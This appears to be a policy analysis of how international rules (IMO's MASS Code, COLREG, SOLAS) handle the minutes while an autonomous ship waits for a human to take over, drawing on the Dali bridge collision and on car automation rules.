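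An uncrewed ship could carry a small, separate controller with its own battery, speed sensor and depth sounder. If the main computer stopped responding, the controller would drop the anchor once the ship was slow enough and the water shallow enough. On a crewed ship, someone could release the anchor by hand at the bow or steer from the steering gear compartment at the stern. They would have to walk there instead of to the bridge, so the owner should include that walk in the response time.

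An anchor would not help in the middle of the Oslofjord, where the water is 200 metres deep. If the ship had also lost propulsion, it would be in an unsafe state and would have to rely on its contingency plan. That might mean calling a tug, which would require a working radio.

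## What the rules now require during a takeover

Two sets of international rules apply to an autonomous ship while it waits for someone to take over. COLREG binds it like any other ship, with no exception for the minutes before an officer is ready. The MASS Code deals with takeovers directly, but it is voluntary and does not limit how long they may last.

The Code also covers only cargo ships that fall under the first chapter of SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, so it excludes passenger ferries such as the *MF Estelle*. That chapter generally covers only international voyages, so the Code also excludes Japan's coastal cargo ships unless Japan chooses to apply it to them.

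### What IMO asks of the crew and the ship

Several chapters of the Code deal with parts of a takeover. They mostly use "should", because the Code is voluntary.

| Subject | What IMO asks for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | People are always able and prepared to take over | Whether an officer on call may sleep |
| Time to respond | People have ample time and enough information to gain situational awareness | How much time is ample |
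| Software | People can take over in a time that minimises risk and disruption | How to judge whether a given time does so |
| Override | The override is simple and gives control immediately | How soon somebody has to be there to use it |
| Fallback states | The owner defines them in advance and can test them, and none creates an intolerable risk | Which manoeuvre to make, and when to start it |
| Alerts | The ship warns people when a critical system is about to leave its design domain | How far ahead the warning comes |
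| Master | The master is on board whenever crew or other people are | How quickly the master has to respond |

The override provision limits only how long the machine can take to hand over control, so it is less strict than it looks. If an officer takes 12 minutes to reach the bridge but gets control one second after pressing the button, the override has still worked as IMO intends.

The provision on software comes closest to limiting how long the whole takeover can last. Under it, people should be able to take control "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations". Taken literally, this would rule out an empty bridge, since the risk is usually lowest with an officer already there. But an owner could argue that 20 minutes is good enough on an empty ocean, where a faster response would make almost no difference. Because the provision sets no limit in minutes, an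 inspector would have no figure to use against either reading.

IMO requires every ship to have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may change during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. The master on board therefore remains responsible throughout the takeover window, even if the bridge is empty, the crew is asleep and nobody is in control.

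A master may work from a remote operations centre only if nobody is on board. If an uncrewed ship rescued someone, it would break this rule by having a person on board but no master. IMO presumably didn't intend to forbid such rescues, since it also wants people picked up from the sea to be able to talk to the remote operations centre. The mandatory version should make clear that these rescues are allowed.

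When command passes to a remote operations centre, or from one centre to another, the new master should have enough time to understand the situation before becoming responsible. No similar provision covers a master on board who has just woken up, since that master was responsible all along.

### "Always prepared" and "ample time"

Two neighbouring provisions are hard to reconcile. Under the first, the people who manage the ship's operations should "always be able and prepared to take over" from its autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task". Under the second, two paragraphs later, they should have "ample time" to establish situational awareness, but someone who still needs that time is not yet prepared to take over.

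On a strict reading, the officer has to be awake and near the controls whenever the software is steering, which would defeat the purpose of leaving the bridge empty at night. On a looser reading, the crew is prepared as long as the ship always alerts them early enough to take over safely. This amounts to SINTEF Ocean's condition, T_DL > T_MR, and would let an officer sleep in mid-ocean.

The looser reading fits the Code's crewing provisions better, because IMO wants crews to have sufficient hours of rest, and the master needs sleep even though he or she is responsible at all times. The looser reading also explains why IMO mentions ample time at all.

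The watchkeeping provisions favour the strict reading. The ship should have an "appropriate and effective watch", with duties that keep people attentive. Remote operators may keep this watch from shore or share it with the crew. The Code does not expressly allow software to keep the watch alone while every qualified person sleeps. A government might accept an officer on call as an appropriate watch, but the owner would have to persuade it.

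Existing binding rules are a bigger obstacle. STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. The Code allows a government to treat a remote operations centre as such a location but has no equivalent provision for a cabin. A ship with an operator awake ashore therefore has a clearer route to approval than one with an officer asleep on board.

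Even the provision for remote centres was controversial. According to IMO's record of the debate, one delegation thought there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as part of the bridge. It also said the new wording should not change existing requirements for bridge watchkeeping.

### What the ship has to do in the meantime

A ship in a fallback state should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea until it returns to normal operation. IMO does not say whether the ship should stop, slow down or turn away. It comes closest to prescribing an action when it says that the automation or a remote operator should be able to release the anchor.

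This freedom makes sense because the best fallback depends on where the ship is, but it leaves the choice to the owner, subject to approval. The record attached to the ship's certificate includes a table of fallback states, with the conditions for entering each one and the planned response. The table has no column for how long the ship can remain in each state or how long the crew needs to take over.

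Under one provision, the navigation system should not be able to change the voyage plan without the master's approval. If an escape route counts as a change, the ship could not follow a newly calculated one while the master was asleep. The master could approve several routes before departure, but the software might still have to alter one on the way. The mandatory Code should specify whether an emergency route needs separate approval.

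IMO also wants the ship to alert people when it enters a fallback state, recognises that it needs to enter one, or cannot do so. The master should receive alerts at all times. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound automatically throughout the ship. The chapters on alerts and navigation include no similar provision for a navigation system failure, although alerts should follow the principles of IMO's existing standard for bridge alarms. An officer can fall asleep again after silencing either alarm, so there is no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

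### No time limit in the chapters or annexes

IMO gives no maximum takeover time in any chapter, certificate form or annex. Its most specific duration for operations is for data storage, as ships should keep their data for at least 30 days. The annexes explain the approval process and the documents that owners should prepare. Even the sample traffic limit in the annexes gives the number of ships as "X".

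The Code's goal-based design does not fully explain why it sets no specific length for a takeover. IMO's safety committee describes only the third part of the Code as goal-based and calls the first two prescriptive. The provisions on readiness, ample time, fallback states and alerts are all in the second part.

Governments could use IMO's approval process to set a limit on takeover time. The owner applies to the Administration, the government of the state whose flag the ship flies. The two should agree on the criteria for judging the ship, and the Administration may attach conditions to its operation. The owner also submits a test plan that covers faults and fallback states. Simulations should not replace full-scale tests, and remote operators should help validate the systems in realistic scenarios.

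Under this process, an Administration could require an owner to call sleeping officers at random times and measure how long they take to assume control, but it could also approve the ship without timing any takeovers.

No national or classification rule appears to set a fixed takeover time for autonomous ships. Classification societies set technical standards for ships and check whether ships meet them. One of them, DNV, summarises the new Code in *IMO MSC 111* (2026), which notes that a master ashore must be able to intervene but gives no deadline. The 12-minute warnings in B ZERO are one project's design choices, and no regulator has made them a general standard.

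Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, considers fallback "possibly the most complex part of the Code". In the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, he asks how a ship would detect that it was nearing its limits, and what evidence would prove its fallback safe. He supports leaving such questions to engineers and regulators, because the Code has to cover everything from small survey vessels to large remotely operated ships. But he warns that the sector could fragment if every supplier, classification society and regulator interprets the Code separately.

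Administrations could easily set different takeover times. One might accept the captains' average estimate of 2.9 minutes, while another requires 20 minutes for an identical ship. Coastal states could add their own limits. According to IMO, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters during the debate on the Code.

### COLREG has no grace period

COLREG applies to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate. States enforce it through their own laws. For example, the Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping (Collision Regulations) (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order* (2012) applies it to Irish ships wherever they are.

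Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". If the software is still working while the officer is on the way, the owner can argue that its cameras, microphones and radar are keeping the look-out. Lawyers and the shipping industry have not settled whether that would satisfy the rule. *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping*, an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes a wide debate over whether uncrewed ships can strictly comply with Rule 5 and several other rules.

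The law firm also mentions research, including Rolls-Royce's MAXCMAS project, that has "allegedly demonstrated" that autonomous vessels can meet or exceed the collision-avoidance rules. Such research may help an owner, but only if the software is working. If the software has failed completely and the officer needs 10 minutes to take over, the ship has no look-out during that time, which breaks Rule 5.

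Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from the rules when this is necessary to avoid immediate danger, but leaving the ship without a look-out doesn't avoid any danger. Under the same rule, the owner, master and crew remain answerable for neglecting any precaution that good seamanship requires. An owner who knew that the software sometimes failed would find it hard to defend leaving the bridge empty near other ships.

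COLREG also uses the phrase "ample time", but applies it to the manoeuvre. Rule 8 requires a ship to act in ample time to avoid a collision, if circumstances allow. An officer therefore needs ample time to understand the situation, then ample time to manoeuvre. Suppose two ships approach head-on at 18 knots each, and a careful officer would start turning when they were four miles apart. If the officer needs 10 minutes to get ready, the ships will close six miles in that time, so the alarm has to sound when they are at least 10 miles apart.

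Few of these duties are defined numerically. Zhang and colleagues note that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard quantitative definition, which makes them difficult to program. They also cite an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor. Human crews evidently break these rules too, so an autonomous ship need not comply perfectly to be as safe as a conventional one, although it is still required to follow the current rules.

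Some rules support a cautious fallback. Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or to "allow more time to assess the situation". Under Rule 7, the ship must assume a risk of collision if there is any doubt. Software that loses track of a nearby vessel should therefore not treat the vessel as gone.

Rule 6 requires a safe speed at all times. Its list of factors includes visibility, traffic and stopping distance, but not how long the crew needs to respond. The Irish text makes clear that other factors can also count, so a ship with an officer in bed may have to go more slowly than one with an officer on the bridge.

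Other rules make it harder to choose a fallback. Under Rule 17, a ship with right of way must keep its course and speed, at least until it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not giving way. A fallback that immediately slows the ship could therefore break this rule and confuse the other crew. Ships must also avoid anchoring in narrow channels and official traffic lanes if they can. If the software can no longer detect other vessels, it can't tell whether to hold its course or give way, so no single fallback will comply with COLREG in every encounter.

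### Whether a waiting ship is "not under command"

COLREG classes a ship that cannot get out of the way as "not under command" if "through some exceptional circumstance" it "is unable to manoeuvre as required by these Rules". Under Rule 18, other vessels in sight of it generally have to keep clear.

The ship has to warn other vessels. Cult of Sea's *Rule 27*, from a reference site for seafarers, lists the signals as two red lights, one above the other, and two balls or similar shapes. A ship moving through the water at night also shows its sidelights and sternlight. In fog it sounds one long blast followed by two short ones, but several other kinds of vessel use the same signal, so a crew that hears it can't tell what is wrong.

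Whether a ship waiting for its crew has this status depends on what has failed. The table gives the most likely answers, but no court seems to have ruled on the question.

| What has happened | Can the ship manoeuvre as COLREG requires? | Is it not under command? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is on the way, and the software can still avoid collisions | Yes | No |
| The software has failed, but the engine and rudder work | Not until somebody takes over | Doubtful |
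| The ship has lost its steering or propulsion | No | Probably yes |

The second case is harder. An owner could argue that the ship can't give way and that a sudden software failure is an exceptional circumstance. Treating the ship as not under command would also be safer for everyone nearby, because other crews would know to keep clear.

On the other hand, the owner chose to leave the bridge empty knowing that the software might fail, and an event the owner has planned for is hardly exceptional. A conventional ship whose only watchkeeper fell asleep would also be unable to give way, but it would be strange to reward its owner with priority over other ships. IMO also states in the Code that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ones.

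The argument against the special status seems stronger, at least when the engine and rudder work and only a person is missing. After a collision, a ship that had shown the signals would have to prove that it could not manoeuvre, which would be hard if an officer had walked onto the bridge a few minutes later and steered it normally.

The signals could still prevent an accident, whatever a court decided later. But with nobody on the bridge, the ship would have to display them automatically, including the daytime shapes. If it did this every time it called an officer, other crews would often see the signals on a ship that was still avoiding collisions by itself. Some conventional ships already misuse them while drifting off a port to wait for orders. Other crews will take the signals less seriously as they see them used unnecessarily more often.

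An earlier IMO review of its conventions concluded that ships making their own decisions would require changes to COLREG, including its terms, lights, shapes and sound signals. Until IMO makes those changes, owners have to classify a ship that is waiting for a human to take over under categories that assume somebody is on board to run it.

### From a voluntary to a mandatory Code

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January 2032. DNV describes 2032 as the earliest possible date. According to IMO's committee report, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept the earlier dates but accepted that it might have to revisit them.

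Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to collect and analyse data from ships that use the voluntary Code. In May 2026 the working group ran out of time to design this phase, so the committee left the task to its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so the session has not yet taken place as of 5 December.

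In December the working group is due to draft a reporting template and specify where IMO will store the data. If the template included fields for when each alarm sounded and when somebody took control, the reports could form the first large record of real takeovers. Ships should already log enough to reconstruct what their automation did, but owners may delete the data after 30 days. IMO would have to collect it regularly or ask owners to keep it for longer.

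The committee has also postponed some of the subjects that matter most for takeovers. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee decided to consider them during the experience-building phase. IMO plans to develop guidance on training and watchkeeping in the same period, with mandatory standards to follow.

DNV points out that IMO can adopt the mandatory Code before it finishes this phase. IMO could therefore make the takeover provisions binding before it has good evidence of how long takeovers last.

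## The case for light regulation of short failures

IMO set no limit on how long a takeover may last, and someone could reasonably argue that it doesn't need one. If a crew will be in control again within minutes, a regulator could set a safety goal, require the owner to prove that the ship meets it, and leave the ship's actions in between to the designers. The argument has four premises:

1. The failure ends soon, because a crew is there to take over.
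2. Little can go wrong in so short a time.
3. Conventional ships have similar gaps, and regulators accept them.
4. Detailed rules could fix a bad manoeuvre in law or deter useful designs.

### Who makes the argument

The first three premises are a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have published them as an argument about takeovers. ABB comes close to the third by comparing a periodically empty bridge with engine rooms that already run unattended. But it also expects that sailing without continuous supervision will "likely require a fundamental revision of the legal system", which does not support leaving the law as it is.

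The fourth premise has defenders. The Society of Maritime Industries, a UK trade body, describes the rules for uncrewed defence vessels as "a prescriptive framework ill-suited to novel technology". It wants regulation of autonomous ships in general to be based on risk and proportionate to the technology. Its members have a commercial interest in quicker approval, but IMO shares some of the concern. One stated objective of its MASS Code is to avoid "the unintended placement of regulatory barriers" to new uses of automation.

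Writers who stress the dangers don't necessarily want detailed rules either. *The MASS Code*, a July 2026 opinion piece by Ramidi, argues that good performance in routine conditions proves little, and that the real test is whether the organisation running the ship notices degradation early, transfers control safely and remains accountable when several safeguards fail together. *Autonomous inland shipping* (Orzechowski, 2025) holds that regulation must above all reduce risk adequately and balance it among the groups affected. The need for balance is a problem for the light-touch argument, because the owner saves money when the bridge is empty, while people on other ships bear part of the risk.

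### Thirty minutes of exposure a year

The second premise depends on how often a failure coincides with danger. There are no published figures for how often these systems fail at sea or how often a ship meets a situation that needs action, so the inputs below are invented.

Suppose the automation fails ten times a year and each takeover window lasts three minutes. The ship then spends 30 minutes a year without adequate human control, or about 0.006% of the time. If an encounter that needs action arises every two hours on average, about 0.25 encounters a year will begin during a window, or one every four years. With a 20-minute window, the ship spends 200 minutes a year without adequate control, and about 1.7 encounters a year will begin during a window.

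Most of these encounters would not end in a collision, because the other ship might turn away or the officer might still have time to act. On these numbers, a short window looks fairly safe for one ship, but a fleet of 1,000 such ships would still have about 250 coincidences a year.

The calculation assumes that failures happen at random moments. But software may fail, or ask for help, precisely because it has met an encounter that it can't handle. If that explains half of the ten failures, at least five a year coincide with a difficult encounter, however short the window is. The general formula is

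expected coincidences a year = N × [p + (1 − p) × w/T]

where N is the number of failures a year, p is the share of them caused by difficult encounters, w is the length of the window and T is the average time between encounters.

| Share of failures caused by encounters | 3-minute window | 20-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 a year | 1.7 a year |
| One in ten | 1.2 a year | 2.5 a year |
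| Half | 5.1 a year | 5.8 a year |

Cutting the window from 20 minutes to three removes 85% of the coincidences in the top row, but only 12% of those in the bottom row. With a three-minute window, even if difficult encounters caused only one failure in 40, those failures would produce about as many coincidences as all the random failures combined.

The simple calculation also leaves out encounters that are already under way when the system fails. If each encounter takes ten minutes to resolve, a random failure overlaps with any that began in the previous ten minutes, as well as any that begins during the window. The expected number of overlaps is then about 1.1 a year for a three-minute window and 2.5 for a 20-minute one. The short window is still better, but by much less than in the simple calculation.

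Keeping failures short therefore makes them unlikely to coincide with danger only if the two are independent. If they aren't, an officer who takes over quickly can still limit the damage, provided that T_DL exceeds T_MR by enough to leave time for the manoeuvre. The regulator can't make that comparison if the owner reports only that the ship is out of control for 30 minutes a year.

Some of the link between calls for the officer and danger is built into the designs. B ZERO calls the officer when visibility is poor, when traffic is heavy or when another ship will pass too close, all of which are dangerous in themselves. A defender of light regulation can reply that such calls usually come with notice, so the software is still in control when the officer starts for the bridge. This is a good reply as long as the forecast is right. Bad weather can also cause equipment failures and make them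 more dangerous, although these failures look more random. For example, the *Viking Sky* lost power in a storm, which then pushed it towards the shore.

### The *Dali*'s four minutes

On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore at night and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six of the eight people working on it died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), gives the sequence of events to the second.

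The *Dali* was a crewed ship with its people already in position, so nobody had to wake up or climb any stairs. Two pilots, the master, the second mate and a helmsman were on the bridge, engineers were in the engine control room, and the bosun, the senior deckhand, was at the bow.

| Time since first blackout | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | A badly connected signal wire causes a breaker to open. The ship loses low-voltage power, including its steering pumps, at 8.9 knots and about 975 metres from the bridge |
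| 0:08 | The main engine shuts down because its cooling pumps have no power |
| 0:58 | The electrician closes the breakers by hand, which restores power and steering |
| 0:59 | The senior pilot phones a dispatcher to have the bridge closed to traffic |
| 1:10 | The emergency generator connects |
| 2:02 | The senior pilot orders the crew to drop an anchor |
| 2:04 | A second blackout begins |
| 2:36 | The electrician restores low-voltage power again |
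| 3:21 | Police stop the traffic onto the bridge |
| 3:42 | The bosun confirms that he has released the anchor |
| 4:09 | The ship hits the pier at 6.4 knots |

A regulator who measured only how long the low-voltage power was out would have missed most of the danger. The power was out for 58 seconds and then for 32, and the crew restored it both times. But the main engine never restarted, so the ship had no propulsion for the last four minutes. The rudder worked again after the first minute, but it had much less effect with the engine off.

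The first blackout also led to the second. The crew had been supplying two generators with fuel through a flushing pump, which is meant for maintenance and doesn't restart by itself after losing power. Fuel pressure fell, and those generators dropped out about two minutes after the first blackout. *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective*, a thesis on increased automation and unmanned operation, identifies such dependent failures as one of the limits of spare equipment and treats the difficulty of repairs at sea as a serious obstacle for uncrewed ships. On the *Dali*, an electrician in the control room could close the breakers within a minute. An uncrewed ship would have to do this automatically or by remote control.

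Restoring power did not remove the cause. Similar blackouts occurred on 12 and 29 April, after the accident but before engineers found the loose wire. A failure that ends quickly may happen again, and a crew that restores everything in under a minute has less reason to look for the cause.

The NTSB concluded that the crew and pilots responded in good time, but that the loss of propulsion so close to the bridge made their actions ineffective. The bosun couldn't release the anchor brake at first, and even an immediate release would probably have come too late. The tug that answered the pilot's call was 3.5 miles away and would have taken 16 minutes to arrive. The bow thruster had shut down in the first blackout, and it wouldn't have worked at the ship's speed anyway.

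The *Dali* case is strong evidence against the second premise as a general claim, because four minutes were enough for a disaster even with a full team at work. It is much weaker evidence about autonomous ships. No automation handed over control, so we can't learn from it how long a takeover lasts or how often one fails. The loose wire could have disabled an autonomous ship in the same way. The case is also well known because it ended so badly. The ship had two other blackouts in port the day before, and neither caused an accident. A sensible owner would also not leave the bridge empty in a harbour channel.

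If nobody had been on the ship's bridge, the ship would probably still have hit the pier, but more people might have died. The police stopped traffic 2 minutes 22 seconds after the senior pilot's phone call, and only 48 seconds before the collision. If a ship's officer had needed three minutes to reach the bridge and had then phoned at once, the same delay ashore would have meant that traffic stopped 73 seconds after the collision. An automatic warning could have been faster, but only if someone had designed one beforehand. The phone call was the most useful thing anyone on the *Dali* did in those four minutes, although discussions of takeovers tend to concentrate on steering.

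### Gaps on conventional ships

The third premise is partly true. Conventional ships lose power, propulsion and steering, and regulators still let them sail. The NTSB obtained US Coast Guard data on 94,218 completed casualty investigations from 2002 to 2023. A loss of power was the initiating event in 2,405 of them, and a loss or reduction of propulsion or steering in another 11,196. Together, these make up about 14% of the investigations.

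Such failures rarely lead to a ship hitting a bridge. Among 328 bridge strikes by large ocean-going vessels, the investigation reports cited a loss of power or propulsion in 15 and steering problems in three. Clearance problems (77) and manoeuvring problems (69) were much more common. Another 79 reports gave no cause or listed it as unknown.

These figures cover only reported casualties. They leave out failures that ended harmlessly and the hours the ships spent at sea, so nobody can use them to calculate how many minutes a year an ordinary ship spends out of control, which the third premise depends on. There also seems to be no count of how often human watchkeepers doze off or stop paying attention, although they certainly do.

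The gaps also differ in what the crew can do during them. When machinery fails in an unattended engine room, an officer on the bridge can still keep a look-out, warn other ships and call for help. Nobody is there to do this when the navigation system fails on an unattended bridge. A closer equivalent is an officer who falls asleep on watch, but regulators don't accept that as a normal part of running a ship. Larger conventional ships carry a bridge watch alarm to catch it. If the officer shows no activity for a set period of 3 to 12 minutes, the alarm prompts the officer and then calls someone else.

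Regulators limit some mechanical gaps tightly too. Under IMO's rules, a ship's emergency generator has to supply power within 45 seconds of a blackout. The *Dali*'s took 70 seconds, probably because a switch did not register in time that an air damper had opened. Yet no standard covers how quickly a ship must recover from a full blackout, which can take anything from minutes to days, according to the NTSB. The rules for conventional ships therefore give some support to both sides, because regulators tolerate long gaps in some functions but set numerical limits where they thought a short gap was dangerous.

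Even if the gaps were equally long, an autonomous ship might have more of them, because its engine can fail like any other ship's and its automated navigation can fail too. Under the Code, IMO wants the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, so the owner has to show that the automation prevents enough human mistakes to make up for the added gaps. It plausibly does, since software doesn't get tired, but an owner can't show this just by pointing out that other ships also break down.

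### Late officers, narrow channels and whole fleets

An average window of three minutes can include some very long ones. If nine takeovers last two minutes and the tenth lasts 12, the average is three and the yearly exposure is still 30 minutes. The expected number of encounters also stays at 0.25 a year, but the harm probably isn't proportional to the time, because many encounters allow for two minutes without a decision and far fewer allow for 12. A stronger argument for light regulation is that the ship can enter a fallback state after, say, four minutes, whether or not anybody has arrived. This limits the long windows, provided that the fallback works and is safe in that place.

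Some windows may not end at all, because the officer is ill, sleeps through the alarm or arrives and can't make sense of the situation. Wróbel and colleagues warn against assuming that people can return to the loop instantly, and the first premise requires that they always return eventually. Suppose nobody responds to one failure in 100, and the ship sails on for four hours until the next person comes to the bridge. That one case would add 2.4 minutes to the average window, nearly doubling it. If handovers failed 4.8% of the time, as in Yildiz and colleagues' model of B ZERO, and each failure also lasted four hours, the average would be about 14 minutes.

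On a ship with a crew, the obvious answer is to call somebody else. A second officer or the master could respond within minutes, and someone would probably hear a ship-wide alarm. Relying on one sleeping person would be a weak design. On an uncrewed ship, calling another operator doesn't help if the link is down.

The calculation also fails in narrow waters. If encounters arose every ten minutes instead of every two hours, the same 30 minutes of exposure a year would include three of them. The seabed and bridge piers are also constant hazards, so a ship in a channel can get into trouble without meeting another vessel. A defender of light regulation can answer that the operational envelope should require a crew on the ship's bridge there. This is convincing, but it limits the argument, because a short window is then acceptable only in waters where the ship has plenty of room.

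Other crews may also misread a ship that holds its course while it waits for its officer. At long range, three minutes of steady sailing probably looks much like a human officer's hesitation, as a defender of light regulation might argue. At close range, the other crew has to decide whether to turn without knowing if the wait will last three minutes or 20. One of the IMO's objectives is for all ships to coexist "without impeding or negatively impacting each other", so the owner's proof of safety should cover what nearby crews are likely to do.

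Shared faults are the last difficulty. If 100 ships each fail ten times a year at random, a control centre gets about three calls a day. If a faulty update makes all 100 fail within the same hour, the operators can't reach most of them within three minutes. Ramidi thinks companies should base staffing on the worst credible demand rather than the average workload.

Shared practices can also spread a weakness. After the accident, the NTSB learned that the crew of at least one other ship run by the *Dali*'s operator had used a flushing pump in the same way. Not every fault spreads, though, and an inspection of the *Dali* and two other ships found no further loose wires. A fleet with identical systems is easier to repair once somebody has noticed a fault, because the same correction works on every ship. But crews may not bother to report failures that last a minute and do no harm.

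### Whether detailed rules would make things worse

The *Dali* also illustrates the fourth premise. Its main engine shut down automatically when the cooling pumps lost power, as required by the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society. The ship's original owner had wanted it to meet those rules, but a later owner chose another society's rules, which did not require the shutdown. The builder then made the shutdown cancellable, but only if someone on the bridge pressed a button within six seconds of the alarm. The NTSB considered this unrealistic with so many other alarms sounding, and concluded that the original configuration had endangered the ship.

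A shutdown that protects an engine can be the wrong response for the ship as a whole. A law that required every autonomous ship to stop when its software failed could cause similar harm in a narrow channel. This is a strong reason not to prescribe one manoeuvre for all ships and all waters.

But leaving a choice open can also go wrong, because somebody other than the regulator then makes it, perhaps without much thought. No regulation or company procedure told the *Dali*'s crew whether to set certain breakers to automatic or manual. The breakers were on manual, so the first blackout lasted 58 seconds instead of about ten. The automatic setting would not have prevented either blackout or kept the engine running, but it would have given the crew about 48 more seconds to work with.

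Payne, Pearson and Stehr, in *Is Regulation really the barrier?*, compare commercial shipping with UK defence, which has used a risk-based approach since 1996. Two of them have worked as regulators. They accept that prescriptive rules can hinder new technology, but think the main difficulty is proving that a new system is safe. One of their examples is a rule that guardrails must be at least 1,000 millimetres high. The rule is meant to stop people from falling overboard, and a designer who knows this can look for other ways to prevent falls. They would put such goals first and keep the detailed measures as one accepted way of meeting them.

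This position is better than choosing between detailed rules and none, but it would not lighten regulation for everyone. Payne and colleagues explain that specialists have traditionally written technical standards for generalists to apply, whereas a risk-based approach needs specialists on every project. After 28 years, the defence sector still has trouble keeping its assessments consistent and deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Commercial shipping has less experience, and some flag states are already less strict than others. A government without enough experts might accept whatever the owner submits.

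Payne and colleagues also want regulators to define how safe is safe enough. IMO's standard is the safety of a conventional ship, which gives an owner no number to compare with 30 minutes of exposure a year. Producing that number would require measuring how often conventional ships go without adequate control, for how long, and how close they are to danger at the time.

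## Ways to regulate the takeover window

A regulator can limit the risk from crew takeovers without first measuring how often conventional ships go without adequate control. Maritime and road rules already specify times for some failures and human responses, and these rules suggest five tools for regulating autonomous ships.

| Tool | What the regulator measures | Who could test it | Backup it suits best |
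|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on response time | Minutes from the alert until someone is fit to take control | The Administration or a classification society, with unannounced calls | An officer on board, or an operator at a console |
| Minimum time alone | Minutes the ship stays safe if nobody responds | The manufacturer, then an independent tester who triggers faults | A sleeping officer |
| Prescribed behaviour | Whether the ship carries out a set manoeuvre or signal | A classification society, in sea trials | An uncrewed ship whose link may fail |
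| Goal with proof | Whether risk assessments and drills show that the ship is safe enough | Specialists who review the owner's evidence | Unusual designs and mixed crews |
| Limits on where the bridge may be empty | Position, traffic and visibility while nobody is on the bridge | Flag and coastal states, using logs and AIS | A sleeping officer |

An Administration can leave the testing to a recognised organisation, such as a classification society. Under the general provisions of SOLAS, the Administration must still guarantee that the inspections are complete (Overheid.nl, *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*, 1974).

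### A cap on the crew's response time

The best-known time limit in SOLAS applies to a machine, the emergency generator. Under the rules reproduced in *SOLAS* (2016), a passenger ship's emergency generator must start automatically and be able to carry its full load within 45 seconds, and a battery must supply power until then. A cargo ship must either have a generator that meets the 45-second limit or carry a battery that can run the emergency lights, navigation lights, fire alarm and internal communications for half an hour.

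This choice is a good model for takeovers because it allows a slow backup if something else covers the delay. An officer who needs 20 minutes to take over may be an adequate backup on a ship that can operate safely on its own for 30 minutes. A flat cap of 10 minutes would rule that officer out.

SOLAS also sets a capacity requirement for emergency power on newer ships. If such a ship needs electricity to restore propulsion after a blackout, its emergency supply must have enough capacity to help do so within 30 minutes. The rule doesn't require the crew to restore propulsion in that time, which fits the NTSB's finding that no standard limits how long recovery may take.

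The bridge watch alarm comes closer to timing a person's response. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) set out a sequence that begins when the officer on watch shows no sign of activity. At the longest permitted setting, the sequence runs as follows.

| Time since the last sign of activity | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | A light flashes on the bridge |
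| 12 minutes 15 seconds | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 12 minutes 30 seconds | An alarm sounds where the backup officer or master is |
| 14 minutes, or up to 15 minutes 30 seconds on a larger ship | An alarm sounds for other crew members |

If the officer collapsed just after resetting the alarm, a ship at 18 knots would cover 3.75 nautical miles before anyone off the bridge heard about it. The longer delay on larger ships gives the backup officer up to three minutes to reach the bridge. That time covers only the walk, not recovering from grogginess or understanding the traffic, so a regulator shouldn't reuse it as a cap on the whole takeover.

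Two features of the alarm are worth copying. It calls more people if the first person doesn't respond, and nobody can cancel it from a cabin, because the reset buttons must be on the bridge, in places with a proper view outside. Likewise, an officer in bed should not be able to stop a takeover alarm from calling someone else.

The alarm also has weaknesses. The master can switch it off, and an officer can press the button without looking up. An owner could get around a cap on takeover time in similar ways, by warning the crew about a drill, rostering the fastest officer that night, or stopping the clock when someone presses a button. Because T_MR starts with the alert, the tester should also record when the fault began.

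A more basic problem is that the watch alarm is incompatible with an empty bridge. It resets only when it detects activity by the officer on watch, so it would go off within about 12 minutes if the officer left it on and went to bed. An owner would need permission to replace it with a system that monitors the software and calls the crew.

IMO has had trouble fitting even this simple device into its other rules. The standard includes an automatic mode that switches the alarm on and off with the autopilot. IMO later advised ships not to use this mode because it was unusable on a ship that complied with SOLAS, according to a notice from Lloyd's Register, a classification society.

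### A minimum time alone

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) addresses almost the same problem in cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver does something else. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a standstill.

The regulation's 10-second figure is the earliest time at which the car may start the manoeuvre after an ordinary demand, not a limit on the driver. Until then the system must keep driving, and it must make the warning more urgent within four seconds of the demand. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. In the terms used for ships, the rule sets a minimum T_DL.

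Ten seconds is long enough only because the regulation also keeps T_MR short. The driver has to stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and leaving the seat for more than a second triggers a takeover demand. The system must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and it has to demand a takeover if the warning lasts 15 seconds. A ship can't keep T_MR this short if its officer is in bed, so its minimum time alone has to be far longer than the car's 10 seconds (20 minutes is 120 times as long).

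The regulation treats foreseeable limits more strictly than unexpected ones. If the car is approaching a motorway exit where the system can't continue, it has to alert the driver early enough that the car can still stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. A ship approaching a strait could follow the same rule.

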